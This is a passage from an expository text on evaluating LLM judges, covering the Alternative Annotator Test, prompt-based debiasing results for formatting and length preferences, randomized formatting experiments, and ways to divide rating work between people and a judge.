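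Comparing 1.2 with 2.8 makes this method look better than it is. Calibration uses five of the six labelled models and leaves only one for testing, so 1.2 is an average of single errors, while 2.8 is the largest of six errors. The six models were also similar enough that guessing each one's share from the average of the other five, without a judge, gives an average error of 2.3 points. The method still roughly halves that error, but it required experts to label all the feedback from five models, and it assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model.

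### The Alternative Annotator Test

The corrections so far estimate one overall figure, such as a win rate. Researchers who want a label for every item need to know whether a model can replace a human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, which requires at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

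The researcher leaves out one annotator and checks, item by item, whether the model or that annotator is closer to the remaining annotators. For categories, "closer" means agreeing with more of them, and for scores it means a smaller average squared difference from their scores. The researcher then calculates the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the model, so ties count toward both.

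The model wins against that annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The researcher repeats the comparison for every annotator, corrects for multiple tests, and accepts the model if it wins against at least half of them.

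For example, suppose an expert is closer to the others on 20 of 100 items, the model is closer on 15, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the expert's share is 85% and the model's is 80%. The model wins because of the 20-point allowance, even though it was closer less often. Passing therefore means the model is not much worse than a typical annotator.

The results varied by task. Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, nearly all the models passed on some datasets, but none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval. With four examples, two models passed on SummEval. Performance also varied within a task. For images of skin lesions, all the tested models passed on questions about color but did poorly on questions about shape.

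The test measures how closely a judge's ratings match those of the other annotators, not whether they are correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model under their test always gives the annotators' majority label or average score, including any bias they share. In the earlier example of Judge A and Judge B, if three experts all made the same 20 errors as the raters, the biased Judge A would pass and Judge B, which is always right, would fail.

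A model can also pass with a bias that the annotators don't have. If it disagrees with three unanimous experts on 10 of 100 pairs, always in favor of the answer with a list, it still passes, and the system that wrote the lists gains 10 points. Beating the annotators also proves little if they are careless or unqualified. Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting how well the annotators agree and using a smaller allowance when agreement is low.

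Newer tests relax some of the requirements. *AltRA-Test* (2026) doesn't require the same people to label every item. It replaces one human label per item with the model's and checks whether agreement within the panel falls too far. Models passed in about half of the set-ups. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares the judge with a left-out person separately on items where people agree and items where they don't, because a single average can hide a difference between the two. Both tests still use the human labels as the standard.

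### Remedies that raise agreement without removing bias

Developers can also try to make the judge less biased. Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt, on five models. The table shows results for the plain prompt, a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and a combined method that adds a scoring guide, presents the two answers in both orders, and counts contradictory verdicts as ties. In LLMBar, unlike in MT-Bench, one answer is always clearly better, but the worse one has superficially attractive features.

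| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

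The scores measure how often each judge matched the human label. The combined method scored highest on MT-Bench with Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison, but it lowered Llama's score on LLMBar by 13 points. Ties explain part of the difference. About 24% of the human labels on MT-Bench were ties, so a judge that declares more ties can match more of them, but on LLMBar a tie counts as an error. Step-by-step reasoning never lowered a score on either test, so it is the safest of these options for an untested judge.

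A judge can agree more with people without becoming less biased. The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but it also raised Claude's preference for markdown from +0.68 to +0.73 and turned its slight preference for shorter answers into a slight preference for longer ones. Reasoning alone reduced the markdown preference to +0.49. No method reduced the preference for length in every judge.

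Telling a judge more firmly to ignore a cue can make it declare a tie instead of choosing. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tested increasingly strict prompts telling judges not to favor answers with citations. On one set of questions, the strictest prompt reduced how often judges chose the better answer when it had no citations, by 89 percentage points for Claude and 98 for GPT-5.5. The judges declared more ties, so a test that counted only how often worse answers with citations won would have recorded an improvement.

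Removing a preference also lowers a judge's measured accuracy when the reference ratings share that preference. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a judge found 52% of the top-rated SummEval summaries before it was corrected for summary length and 43% afterward. Length had a correlation of 0.79 with the human scores in that collection. As with length adjustments on leaderboards, the scores can't show whether the longer summaries were really better.

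### Testing people and judges together

A fair comparison starts with a written criterion. For the two systems in the example, the criterion could be which answer contains fewer factual errors, in which case formatting should not affect the rating. If the criterion is which answer users prefer, formatting may be a legitimate reason to choose one, and the raters should be a sample of those users rather than experts.

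The researcher then randomly assigns the formatting cue. In half of the pairs, system A's answer has lists and system B's is plain prose, and in the other half the formatting is reversed. People and the judge rate the same pairs, but each person sees only one version of a pair. When A has the lists, it wins 56% of human votes and 65% of the judge's. When B has them, A wins 44% and 35%. The difference, 12 points for people and 30 for the judge, measures how strongly each responds to formatting.

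Randomizing also cancels most of the bias in the comparison, as averaging over swapped author labels did in the Queneau experiment. Averaged over both halves, A wins 50% of the votes from people and from the judge. The typical error is now about 3.5 points for 200 human votes and 0.5 for 10,000 judge votes, so the judge becomes the better choice, even though it is still more biased. Prediction-powered inference could not achieve this with the original human votes. However, the method works only for cues that the researcher has thought of and can change, and the bias cancels exactly only if formatting helps both systems equally.

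Other biases require a check against something more reliable than ordinary ratings. Researchers can use answers they can verify, such as sums or programs, or insert errors into good answers and count how many each rater catches. Otherwise, experts can rate a random subset without seeing the authors' names, the judge's verdicts or the crowd's votes. The average difference between the experts' ratings and the crowd's estimates the crowd's remaining bias, and the same comparison estimates the judge's.

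This subset may need to be larger than researchers expect. If people and the judge choose differently on about a fifth of pairs, researchers can use 300 expert-rated pairs to measure the difference between their biases to within about five points. That is enough to distinguish a bias of 15 points from one of 6, but not 6 from 3, which would take about 900 pairs. Researchers who use the subset to choose a prompt or a voting rule need fresh pairs to test their choice, because it will have done well on the old pairs partly by luck.

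After estimating the bias and noise of both the crowdworkers and the judge, the researcher can calculate the typical error of each at the number of ratings the budget allows and choose the one with the smaller error. If neither is accurate enough, prediction-powered inference can combine the expert ratings with the judge's, or with the crowdworkers' if those are closer to the experts'.

Dividing the work between people and a judge requires knowing which errors the judge makes. A common plan is to have people review only the answers the judge rejects. Suppose 75 of 1,000 answers are invalid and the judge has the error rates from the Singapore study. It rejects about 19 of the invalid answers and 37 valid ones. People who review these rejected answers can restore the valid ones, but they never see the other 56 invalid answers, which the judge approved. To estimate how many errors remain, they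 also have to check a random sample of the approved answers.
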